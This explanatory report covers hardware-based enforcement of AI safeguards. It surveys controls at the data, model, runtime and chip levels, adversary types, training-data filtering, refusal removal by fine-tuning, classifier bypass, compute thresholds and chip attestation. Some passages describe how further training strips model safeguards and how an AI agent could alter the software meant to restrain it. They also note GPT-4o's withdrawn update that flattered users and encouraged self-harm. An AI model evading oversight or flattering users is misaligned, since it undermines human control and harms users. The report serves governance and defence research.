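# Enforcing AI safeguards in hardware: what controls at the data, model, runtime and chip levels would require

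## The four levels at which an AI system can be controlled

Hardware enforcement of AI safeguards means using functions built into computer chips to check or enforce compliance with rules about how people develop and run AI systems. These chips, called AI accelerators or AI chips, are processors that perform the calculations needed to train and run AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. Proposals range from a chip that helps show which country it is in to a chip that slows down or stops when its permission to operate expires. Some of this technology exists today, but much of it has not been built.

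The four levels at which someone can control an AI system are, from highest to lowest, the data the model learned from, the model itself, the software that serves the model, and the chips.

### From training data to chips

The developer of a language model first collects training data, mostly text and computer code. A control at the data level is a rule about what goes into that data. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentions a US executive order of October 2023 that required developers to report models trained with biological sequence data above a certain amount of computation. A later order revoked it in January 2025. The weakness of such rules is that outsiders have little besides the developer's word to tell them what a model was trained on.

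Training turns the data into weights, the numbers a model learns. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model or alter it. The usual control at this level is alignment training, in which the developer trains the model further to decline certain requests. Every copy of the resulting weights includes this safeguard, but anyone with a copy can also remove it through more training. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a small amount of further training removed such safeguards within minutes.

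To serve users, the developer or a cloud company loads the weights into a runtime, the software and machines that run the model. Every input and output passes through the runtime, so it is the natural place for a guardrail, a program that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions against a rule. If the model works as an agent, opening files and running commands by itself, the runtime also determines which files and commands it can use. These controls don't restrict someone who has copied the weights and runs them on other machines.

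The chip level, below the runtime, consists of the accelerators and their firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip and loads before everything else. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that reduce a chip's memory resources while a model is running. In tests on a simulated NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre GPU, cutting the L2 cache, a shared memory, to an eighth of its size lowered performance by as much as 80% in the stage where a language model processes its prompt. The cut made almost no difference to the stage where the model produces its answer, but longer delays in the same cache did slow it.

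The example also shows that controls at lower levels lose access to meaning. A guardrail works on the meaning of a request, while a circuit in the memory system has only traffic and timing to work with. Ma and Forzani accept this loss because an agent with wide permissions runs alongside the software meant to restrain it and may be able to change that software.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

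Controls differ in what they do as well as in the level at which they operate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed or existing mechanisms by function. Monitoring means observing what happens, verification means showing that a claim is true, and enforcement means preventing or stopping something, or penalizing it afterwards.

Suppose the owner of a data centre has promised to keep every training run below some limit. An inspector could read the electricity meter, which is a form of monitoring. Large training runs draw heavy power for long stretches, so the reading is some evidence of their presence, but climate simulations and molecular modelling draw heavy power too. Ansari points out that nobody has published this method's false alarm rate.

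Verification needs evidence tied to the promise itself. The owner, called the prover, makes a claim about its chips or models, and the inspector, called the verifier, checks it. Part of the evidence might be an attestation, a signed report from the hardware that identifies the device and the software it loaded. But the prover usually wants to reveal very little, since the weights and training data may be trade secrets or state secrets.

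Enforcement would prevent the run from passing the limit, perhaps by stopping the chips. It does not always require special hardware. Cloud companies already suspend the accounts of customers who break their terms, though that has no effect on anyone who owns their machines.

A law could easily include monitoring without enforcement, or enforcement without monitoring, and political arguments are often about which of them a measure contains. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips stay in authorised places. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters of the bill, quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Under that clause, a chip could fail its location check and keep working. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, uses the slogan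 "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The concern about spyware is about monitoring, while the concern about kill switches is about enforcement.

A mechanism can also provide enforcement without verification. Ma and Forzani design the throttle but leave open what should trigger it. They discuss using a detector on the chip, which would require better methods than now exist for reading a model's internal workings. They also discuss using a signed command from a trusted authority, in which case the chip would enforce whatever that authority decides, rightly or wrongly.

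According to Ansari's ratings, most of the controls an authority could use today are monitoring or administrative enforcement, such as export controls and account suspensions. Metering computation on the chip, proving how a model was trained and building off-switches into hardware still need research and development. An international treaty would rely most on these mechanisms, which are among the least mature.

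### Safety controls and sovereignty controls

A safety control is a measure meant to prevent dangerous development or use of AI. One example is Ma and Forzani's throttle, which they intend for a model whose behaviour has become a threat. A sovereignty control lets a state or organisation keep authority over its data, models or chips, or over chips it has exported.

A recent example of a sovereignty control is NVIDIA's announcement on 30 November 2026 of closer oversight of who buys, deploys and uses its technology worldwide. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, cloud companies outside the United States that rent out NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs will have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to prove where the GPUs are. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that inspectors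 will also make checks on site. The checks are meant to keep chips out of restricted countries, and a cloud company could pass all of them even if its customers were training AI models recklessly.

The same mechanism can still serve both purposes. A second think-tank paper, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), describes a chip that needs an active licence and uses it up as it performs operations. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or turns off. According to CNAS, this could be used to disable smuggled chips, or chips that someone is using in breach of an international agreement. The circuitry would be identical, but the condition for getting the next licence would differ. For smuggling, it might be evidence that the chip is still in the country it was sold to. For an international agreement, it might be evidence that a training run stayed below an agreed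 size.

That flexibility appeals to whoever issues the licences, but Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disablement because it would give leverage to the few states that produce them, above all the United States. A government that accepts remote disablement for safety has no guarantee that it won't also be used as leverage.

The two aims can also conflict directly. Gomes argues that models with freely downloadable weights are one of the few ways for countries without large data centres to build independent AI capacity. A ministry can run such a model on its own servers and adapt it to its needs. But anyone who downloads the model, including the ministry, can also remove its guardrails.

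### Three kinds of adversary

Whether a control works depends on who is trying to get round it. CNAS follows the convention in computer security and calls any such party an adversary, even a firm that is only dodging a regulation. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary.

The mildest adversary is a company cutting corners. It wants to avoid a fee or a report, and it works mainly through software, for instance by disguising its computing jobs. Ansari judges that existing protections can in principle deal with this. High-end AI chips already contain a root of trust, a small part of the chip that holds secret keys and on which the chip's other security checks depend. The chips can use it to reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. A company also has customers, staff and a legal address, so it has a lot to lose if it is caught.

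A well-funded criminal group operating from a tolerant country has fewer such worries. It could realistically mount physical attacks on selected chips, using equipment that anyone can buy. Some proposals rely on thousands of security circuits spread across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari doubts that circuits this small have room for the defences that payment card makers have found necessary.

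A state with physical possession of the chips has specialised laboratories, plenty of time and no risk of being interrupted by police. Ansari thinks that even a state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time, and sees a greater danger in tampering during design or manufacture, which could put the same hidden weakness into a whole production run. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the defences against such tampering in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* and found that no single technique gives enough protection.

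An assurance that holds against the company may fail against the state because it relies on assumptions about the attacker that are true only of the company. For example, a signed report from a chip can be trusted only while the signing key stays secret. A firm that attacks only through software is unlikely to obtain that key, but a laboratory that can take the chip apart might. CNAS says that commercial chip security is not usually designed to stop a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* therefore calls for stronger protection before anyone relies on these features in hostile settings, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that firmware-based off-switches could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attack.

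Ansari would accept hardware that can be altered, provided that altering it costs companies and criminals more than complying would, and that a state that alters it leaves traces. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. This is sensible for a state that has signed a treaty and admits inspectors. It does much less about a state running smuggled chips in a building closed to inspectors, because no inspector would see a broken seal. CNAS accounts for this difference by distinguishing minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and suggests that tamper-evident chips could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible.

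*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes a similar gap between protecting AI companies' research secrets from criminals and protecting them from states. It matches five levels of security to five levels of attacker. The third level adds meaningful protection against organised cybercrime and is probably within reach of an ordinary company. The fourth and fifth would change how the company works day to day and might require government help.

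Ma and Forzani add a newer kind of adversary, the AI model itself, acting as an agent inside the system that runs it. They assume that neither the model nor any person can alter the circuits on the chip. That is a fair assumption for software, but whether a state with a chip laboratory could alter the circuits is in dispute.

### Why chips attract attention

Datasets and model weights can be copied at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object that can only be in one place. Ansari, summarising earlier work, gives three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and regulators can measure the work the chips do by counting FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic unit of training computation).

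In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) trace the AI chip supply chain to very few firms. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If these firms adopted a rule, it would reach nearly every new AI chip.

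Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Although chips can be counted, most have not been traced to a specific facility. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's figures, put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owning company. They had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total, in an effort limited to large sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also warns that its estimates track ownership, not use, and that its figures for China omit smuggled chips, which matter most to export-control officers. Finding hidden facilities also gets harder as AI methods improve, because a facility can be smaller each year and still matter.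 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computation a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

### Devices that already enforce rules

Consumer electronics have enforced rules in hardware for years. CNAS cites the iPhone, whose security module accepts only legitimate firmware and operating systems. This helps block unauthorised applications and makes a stolen phone less useful to the thief. Google uses chip-level checks to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Many online games use a component called a trusted platform module to catch cheats. Licensing has a commercial precedent too. Intel On Demand, which Ansari mentions, keeps certain processor features locked until the customer pays for them.

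CNAS also cites the Clipper chip, a precedent that went badly and gives people reason to be suspicious of hardware controls. The chip, which came from the US National Security Agency, was promoted as improving security but contained a back door through which officials could read private data.

The successful cases show that a chip can block something its owner wants to do, but they are weaker evidence that controls would hold on AI chips with unfriendly owners. Apple writes the rule for the iPhone, holds the keys and sells the phone to people who mostly want it to work. A state would also have more to gain than a phone thief, because defeating the protection on its AI chips might let it train a frontier model in secret.

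For a chip to enforce oversight, someone would have to write the rule in terms of things the chip can measure. The chip would have to report accurately what it is running and, for some rules, where it is and what work it has done. It would also have to be able to block work that breaks the rule. The hardware would have to still match its maker's description, possibly after years in the possession of an owner who wants to alter it. Someone whom both the owner and the verifier are willing to trust would have to hold the keys.

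## Choosing the level that can carry a rule

Most safety rules aim to prevent harms that machines cannot measure. A law might ban using AI to design a biological weapon, but no chip reading or software log entry corresponds to that activity. Enforcing the law with a technical control therefore requires a measurable proxy for the harm, such as the texts in a training set or the number of operations in a training run. The choice of proxy largely determines which of the four levels can enforce the rule.

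A government might forbid developers to train on a listed dataset, require models to go through an evaluation before release, cap the computation used in any training run, ban the use of a chip or model outside a given country, and require a guardrail to stay on whenever a model is running. Checking each of these five rules would take different evidence, even if the government adopted them all for the same reason.

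### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject before that stage begins. If the model never learns the subject, it should provide little information about it even after someone disables its refusals.

The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2025. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on about 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). One model learned from the full data, and others from versions without text on biology that might bear on biological weapons. To find that text, the team searched for documents with at least two terms from a list, which flagged about 8% of the total. A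 classifier, a small model that sorts texts into categories, could then identify harmless documents to keep, using less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the missing subject, at least when the test did not show the possible answers. Their general abilities did not suffer. The team then trained them further on the missing subject, as an attacker would. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models had regained some of the knowledge but still scored well below the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

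That is a big improvement, but from a very low base. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.06% of what the models processed in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat that amount of training as enough to undo the filter and estimate that it would cost under $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the larger obstacle, since O'Brien and colleagues report that the fairly harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

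Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, also ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models of up to 3 billion parameters. Performance on viral proteins fell, more so in larger models, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. Training on the withheld families restored performance on viral proteins, which cost at most about $80 in rented chip time for the largest model. A single family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences, so the average is a poor measure of how well the filter worked on the other families.

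Two other teams have looked for stronger versions, using medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was so poor at medical text that training on unfiltered data would have matched it with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered documents and, at intervals during pretraining, also adjusted the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed ones. At about a billion parameters, restoring the lost performance took 20 times as much further training as after filtering alone, but still only about 2 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the pretraining.

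It's unclear whether this protection keeps pace as models grow. Rathi and Radford found larger models needed less retraining as a share of their pretraining, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found they needed more. The results may not conflict, because Maiwald and colleagues gave models of every size the same amount of pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

One developer has now tried filtering on a model near the frontier. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters whose weights it planned to publish. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, lower than the 90.5% for a similar version without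 these measures but still higher than its predecessor.

A drop of under ten points is small compared with the biology results, which may be because a model needs many of the same abilities to attack software as to write and repair it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list hacking as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate the dangerous ability from the useful one. Filtering also seems to work poorly on tendencies that don't depend on precise facts, such as producing toxic text.

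Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. The researchers prevented this by adding a second technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. But every combination of defences they tested failed when they both trained the model further and supplied the passage.

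O'Brien, the study's lead author, wrote in autumn 2026 that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and worried that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture" (O'Brien, 2026). In 2025 O'Brien had reasoned that a model able to look up dangerous information would add little, because a person with a search tool could read it directly. O'Brien dropped that argument after finding that AI agents running experiments around the clock greatly help even someone who already knows how to code.

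The data level is still the only natural place to enforce the rule against using a listed dataset, because it is the only level where the dataset itself is present. Testing the finished model is an indirect check. Knowledge of the subject may have come from other data, and an apparent lack of it may mean that the model was trained on the dataset and had the knowledge suppressed afterwards. Developers' own documents often don't show whether the dataset was used either. Casper and colleagues note that one evaluation found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Such cases are difficult to compare because developers often don't report how much data they removed.

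### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training comes after pretraining. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining, and the weights shift until refusing becomes the usual response. The underlying knowledge mostly remains, so a little further training can bring it back out.

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Rathi and Radford compared a leading unlearning method with their token filter. At their largest model size, the filtered model took 13 times as much retraining to recover the knowledge as the unlearned model. Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, which steers dangerous knowledge into a small set of parameters during training, so that the developer can delete them before release and keep a complete version for trusted users. Other people can still train the publicly released model.

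Researchers have also tried to make refusals harder to remove, for instance by simulating tampering during training and adjusting the model to withstand it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had such defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised this score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

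Hossain and colleagues also note that, in earlier research, teams proposing a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result from outside testers is several hundred. A regulator should probably discount any durability figure that comes only from a defence's designers.

Anyone who has a model's weights can train a safeguard out with the same methods the developer used to train it in. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at most make this onerous. The developer also can't correct a mistake once the weights are released. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people download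 more than 3 million times a month.

Keeping the weights private avoids much but not all of this. Some companies let customers fine-tune (train further) a closed model through an online service. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used such a service to break down a closed model's safeguards for less than 20 cents.

A rule about evaluation nonetheless belongs at the model level, since evaluators test the finished weights. In Britain, the AI Security Institute already tests models before release, by agreement with developers and without a legal mandate. An evaluation covers only the version the evaluators received and the methods they tried. If the weights are going to be public, a fair test has to include versions that the testers have deliberately tampered with, because some users will have such versions. A rule that required only evaluation before release would not ensure that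 these were tested.

### Checking inputs and outputs

Companies that keep their weights private can put classifiers around the model. An input classifier checks each request before the model processes it, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user gets it. Some classifiers instead examine the model's internal activity as it runs. Each classifier produces a score, and the operator chooses the score at which to block.

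A stricter cutoff score stops more harmful requests but also blocks more innocent ones, and innocent requests are far more common. If a service handles 100 million harmless requests a day and its classifier wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it blocks 100,000 harmless requests a day. The classifier also adds computation to every request. To judge a guardrail, a regulator would therefore need to know its miss rate, its false alarm rate and how much computation it adds, all measured at the same cutoff.

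A list of forbidden words won't work, because meaning depends on context. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which might belong to medicine or to computer security. Their classifiers for sorting training data suggest that judging context need not take much compute, since small models trained for the task picked out medical words better than a larger general-purpose model. But some chatbot users, unlike the people who wrote the training documents, try to fool the classifier. Rathi and Radford note that people have bypassed leading companies' classifiers using few resources.

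A company that hosts its own model can at least respond when someone gets past its classifier, because it can keep logs, suspend the account or update the classifier. But watching individual requests is more intrusive than measuring training runs, and the law on it is less developed.

All of this assumes an operator who wants the guardrail to work. In a second taxonomy, *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models while people are using them. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but Ansari finds them ready only where the deployer, the organisation running the model, cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Casper and colleagues say that developers can usefully release filters alongside an open-weight model, but that anyone running the model can trivially switch them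 off.

The runtime is the right place for a guardrail, but a rule that the guardrail must always be on needs support from something the deployer cannot change. That need is one of the better arguments for involving the chip.

### What a chip can measure

Data-centre GPUs already record much of their own activity. According to Ansari's earlier paper on hardware, NVIDIA's H100 can record floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use, and the traffic on its connections to other GPUs and the host computer. A chip can also check whether its firmware has a valid signature from the manufacturer.

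Software can use measurements like these to work out roughly what kind of job is running, because AI training involves a high proportion of multiply-and-add operations and large runs involve heavy traffic between machines. Ansari cites classifiers that used power, network and processor data from a computing cluster to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That figure comes from a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on disguised jobs. The H100's counters are also vulnerable because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. Making a count that an unfriendly owner can't falsify is a separate engineering problem.

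Even a perfect count of operations would not show what the chips were computing. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models on filtered and unfiltered data with the same design, number of steps and budget of about 315 billion tokens. A meter on the chips would have given essentially the same total for both, although one model was much better with viral proteins. O'Brien and colleagues likewise trained their filtered and unfiltered language models on equal numbers of tokens. In both studies, the difference that mattered for safety came from the training data.

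Purpose is even harder to detect. A hospital laboratory and a weapons programme could run the same model on the same type of chip and ask it similar questions. They differ in how people use the answers, perhaps months later and in another building.

Signed code partly solves this problem. If the hardware can identify the software that has loaded, it can confirm that this includes an approved guardrail, which can then classify requests by their meaning. The hardware check does not make the guardrail more accurate, and an approved classifier that misses half of all harmful requests would still pass.

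### Training computation as a proxy for danger

Lawmakers have mostly based their rules on the total number of operations in a training run, one of the quantities a chip can count. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. Counting operations also avoids arguments over capability tests.

The main threshold in force is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents, although it can try to rebut the presumption. Under non-binding guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. In the United States, an executive order of October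 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Britain has comparable benchmarks in an emerging code of practice with no statutory force.

A threshold like this is well suited to checking because it ties a rule to physical equipment. The US order also covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, at full speed to reach the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. An inspector who knew which chips a building contained could use the same calculation to work out whether a forbidden run was possible there. At present, though, regulators depend on what developers report. Ansari found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical means of verifying the figures.

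As a measure of danger, the total is much weaker. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the lower European figure. The further training that attacked the filter used about 305 million tokens, or roughly 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly 800,000 times less than the 10^25 threshold. Maiwald and colleagues needed a similar amount, between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, to restore the largest protein model. A rule that covers only large training runs will miss both the retraining that removes a safeguard and small specialised models, however dangerous their subject.

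Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, having it try a problem many times, or giving it tools and a memory. In an illustration from Ansari's *Beyond Training*, one design needs 10^26 FLOP of training to reach a capability that another reaches with only 10^24, because the second does more computation each time it answers. None of the thresholds above counts that later computation.

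A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. According to Ansari, the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. But the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen. If it kept halving about every eight months, as it did for language models between 2012 and 2023, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about an eighth as much in two years and would fall below the threshold.

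These trends call for opposite corrections. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would spare developers whose models are no longer exceptional. But it would also exempt more models that have become capable with less computation. The AI Act allows the threshold to be updated but provides no formula for doing so. A threshold is therefore most defensible as a first screen for deciding which developers must answer further questions.

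### The open-weight argument for hardware

Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox*, from April 2026, makes a broader case for moving AI governance into hardware. It begins with the uneven distribution of computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions (areas where cloud companies run their data centres), and only 30 have regions that offer GPUs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Most other countries can't train a frontier model, but they can download one and adapt it.

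If richer countries restrict those downloads and offer nothing instead, Gomes expects people to turn to informal copies, smuggled chips and suppliers beyond the reach of regulators, leaving governments knowing less about who is using AI and for what. The files would probably leak despite the restrictions. Gomes compares model weights with encryption software, whose export governments failed to restrict in the 1990s because code is so easy to copy. Because chips are physical, Gomes proposes letting weights circulate widely and attaching the safeguards to the machines that run them.

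Gomes suggests starting with three rules. Training runs above a set size would leave a signed record of the computation and the hardware involved. The most capable models would run only as registered instances, which would stop unauthorised copying. Chips would have to confirm their compliance at regular intervals or lose some of their capabilities. The rules would rely on trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor, and on FlexHEG, a proposal to seal each AI chip together with a separate guarantee processor.

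The prediction that restrictions drive people elsewhere is plausible, but Gomes's evidence for it also casts doubt on the claim that chips are easier to control because they are physical. In one of the main examples, a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that people evade restrictions, including those on chips. Gomes concedes that badly chosen hardware rules could also push users towards ungoverned alternatives.

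The removal of safeguards poses a more serious difficulty. Gomes criticises European rules because the most dangerous modifications take so little computation that they fall below any threshold for a "significant" change. To address this, the paper proposes logging training runs and limiting computation that has no signed record. But the first of its three rules also applies only above a threshold, and a threshold low enough to catch this kind of retraining would catch nearly everyone. Maiwald and colleagues report that restoring their largest model took between 12 and 20 hours on a single H100. Ordinary researchers and companies routinely run jobs of that size, so a regulator would have to find the harmful ones among an enormous number of records that contain only quantities.

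Many models don't need a data-centre chip. Gomes describes how compressed models now run on consumer computers, which would have none of the proposed mechanisms. The paper argues for patience by comparison with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, which also started with new production and tolerated old stock for years. That comparison is reasonable for models that will always need the newest accelerators, but much less convincing for a model that already fits on a laptop.

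The rule on registered instances may give up the openness it was supposed to protect. Gomes defines an open-weight model as one that other people can download, run and adapt, and treats their ability to run it without continuing to depend on a central provider as the core of the regulatory problem. A model that works only on machines registered with some authority would keep its users dependent in this way. Requiring registration is closer to licensing a model than to releasing it, though it might be a good policy for the most capable models.

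Hardware could still fill two important gaps. Chips with the right functions might prevent a deployer from switching off a guardrail undetected. They could also count the computation used in training, so that others need not take the developer's word for it. Both benefits apply only to work done on such chips. Hardware does little to verify what was in the training data or how good an evaluation was, or to stop someone from briefly retraining a model on their own machine. Gomes accepts that no single layer is enough and would combine hardware with software safeguards, institutions and legal liability.

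### Five rules and where they fit

The best level for enforcing a rule against use outside a country depends on whether the rule covers chips, copies of a model, or access to a hosted model. Hardware can at least offer evidence of where a chip is, but nothing in a model's file records where its copies are. If a company hosts the model and sells access to it, the company can enforce the rule at runtime by checking customers' identities, although Ansari warns that customers can spread their work across several providers.

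| Rule | Level that can carry it | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| No training on a listed dataset | Data, through the developer's records of what went into training | Whether the records are complete, and whether the model learned the same material from another source |
| An evaluation before release | Model | Whether the tests were demanding enough, whether the released weights are the ones the evaluators tested, and what the model can do after others retrain it |
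| A cap on training computation | Chip, if it has a count that its owner cannot alter | Work on chips without such a count, whether separate runs contributed to one model, and whether a model below the cap is dangerous |
| No use outside a country | Chip for hardware; runtime for a hosted model | Where copies of the weights are running, and whether people abroad are using a chip remotely |
| A guardrail always on | Runtime, with the chip confirming which software loaded | Whether the guardrail catches what it should, and what happens to copies of the model on other machines |

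## Proving which software and safeguards are running

A law can require a guardrail to stay on, but the people who depend on it rarely have access to the machine. A user may send a request to a company that rents its servers from another company abroad, and either company might save money by skipping the guardrail. Attestation gives the user or a regulator evidence that does not depend on either company's word. That evidence comes from a chain of steps that starts in the chip factory, and the verifier has to trust somebody at each step.

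### From a key in the chip to a checked report

During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each of its recent data-centre GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key, which NVIDIA has certified. A valid signature shows that the message came from a genuine chip, but the verifier has to trust that NVIDIA certified only genuine chips and that nobody has since extracted the key. The key and the fixed circuits that use it form the chip's root of trust.

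The next step is secure boot. When the GPU starts, it checks the firmware's signature and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset. Secure boot ensures that the firmware is NVIDIA's own, but the verifier must still trust NVIDIA to write firmware without mistakes and to guard its signing key.

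The server's main processor starts up in a similar way. The motherboard's firmware checks the signature on the program that starts the operating system, that program loads the core of the operating system, and the core checks the drivers. Some of these signatures come from operating-system companies such as Microsoft and Red Hat, so those companies must be trusted too.

Secure boot controls which software loads but gives an outsider no evidence of what loaded. To provide that evidence, the hardware measures the code, which means it computes a hash, a short string of digits derived from the code. Changing one character of the code produces a completely different hash, and finding two programs with the same hash is practically impossible. The hash therefore identifies a program without revealing it. The verifier has to trust that the designer built the hardware to measure all the code that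 matters.

To get a report, the verifier sends the machine a nonce, a random number used only once. The hardware signs the nonce and the measurement together. Without the nonce, the prover could replace the software and then present an old report. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further precaution, in which the measured program puts its own encryption key into the report. The verifier can then tell that its connection ends inside that program rather than on another machine.

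*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists the three checks that the verifier makes last. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the nonce must be the one the verifier sent, and the measurement must match an expected value. For NVIDIA's firmware, the expected value comes from a file called a reference integrity manifest. NVIDIA also runs an online service that makes this comparison and includes measurements from the main processor.

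For other software, the expected value might come from the developer, an auditor or the verifier's own copy of the program. If it comes only from the developer, a match shows that the developer is running the program it named, but the verifier must still trust the developer's account of what that program does.

### Trusted execution environments on AI chips

A measurement taken at startup would be of little use if the machine's owner could then alter the program. A trusted execution environment prevents this by isolating the program from everything else on the machine. On Intel and AMD server processors, it often takes the form of a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The cloud company's administrators can start and stop it, but they can't read or change its contents. The industry calls this confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects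 data in storage and in transit, and confidential computing extends that protection to data in use.

An AI model also needs a GPU, which by default has no access to the virtual machine's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two ways to connect them. In the older one, software puts encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies it into its own protected memory and decrypts it there. Each message has a tag that exposes any alteration, and both ends count messages so that they can reject a repeated one. Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper, can instead encrypt the connection directly if the main processor supports it, which avoids the extra copying.

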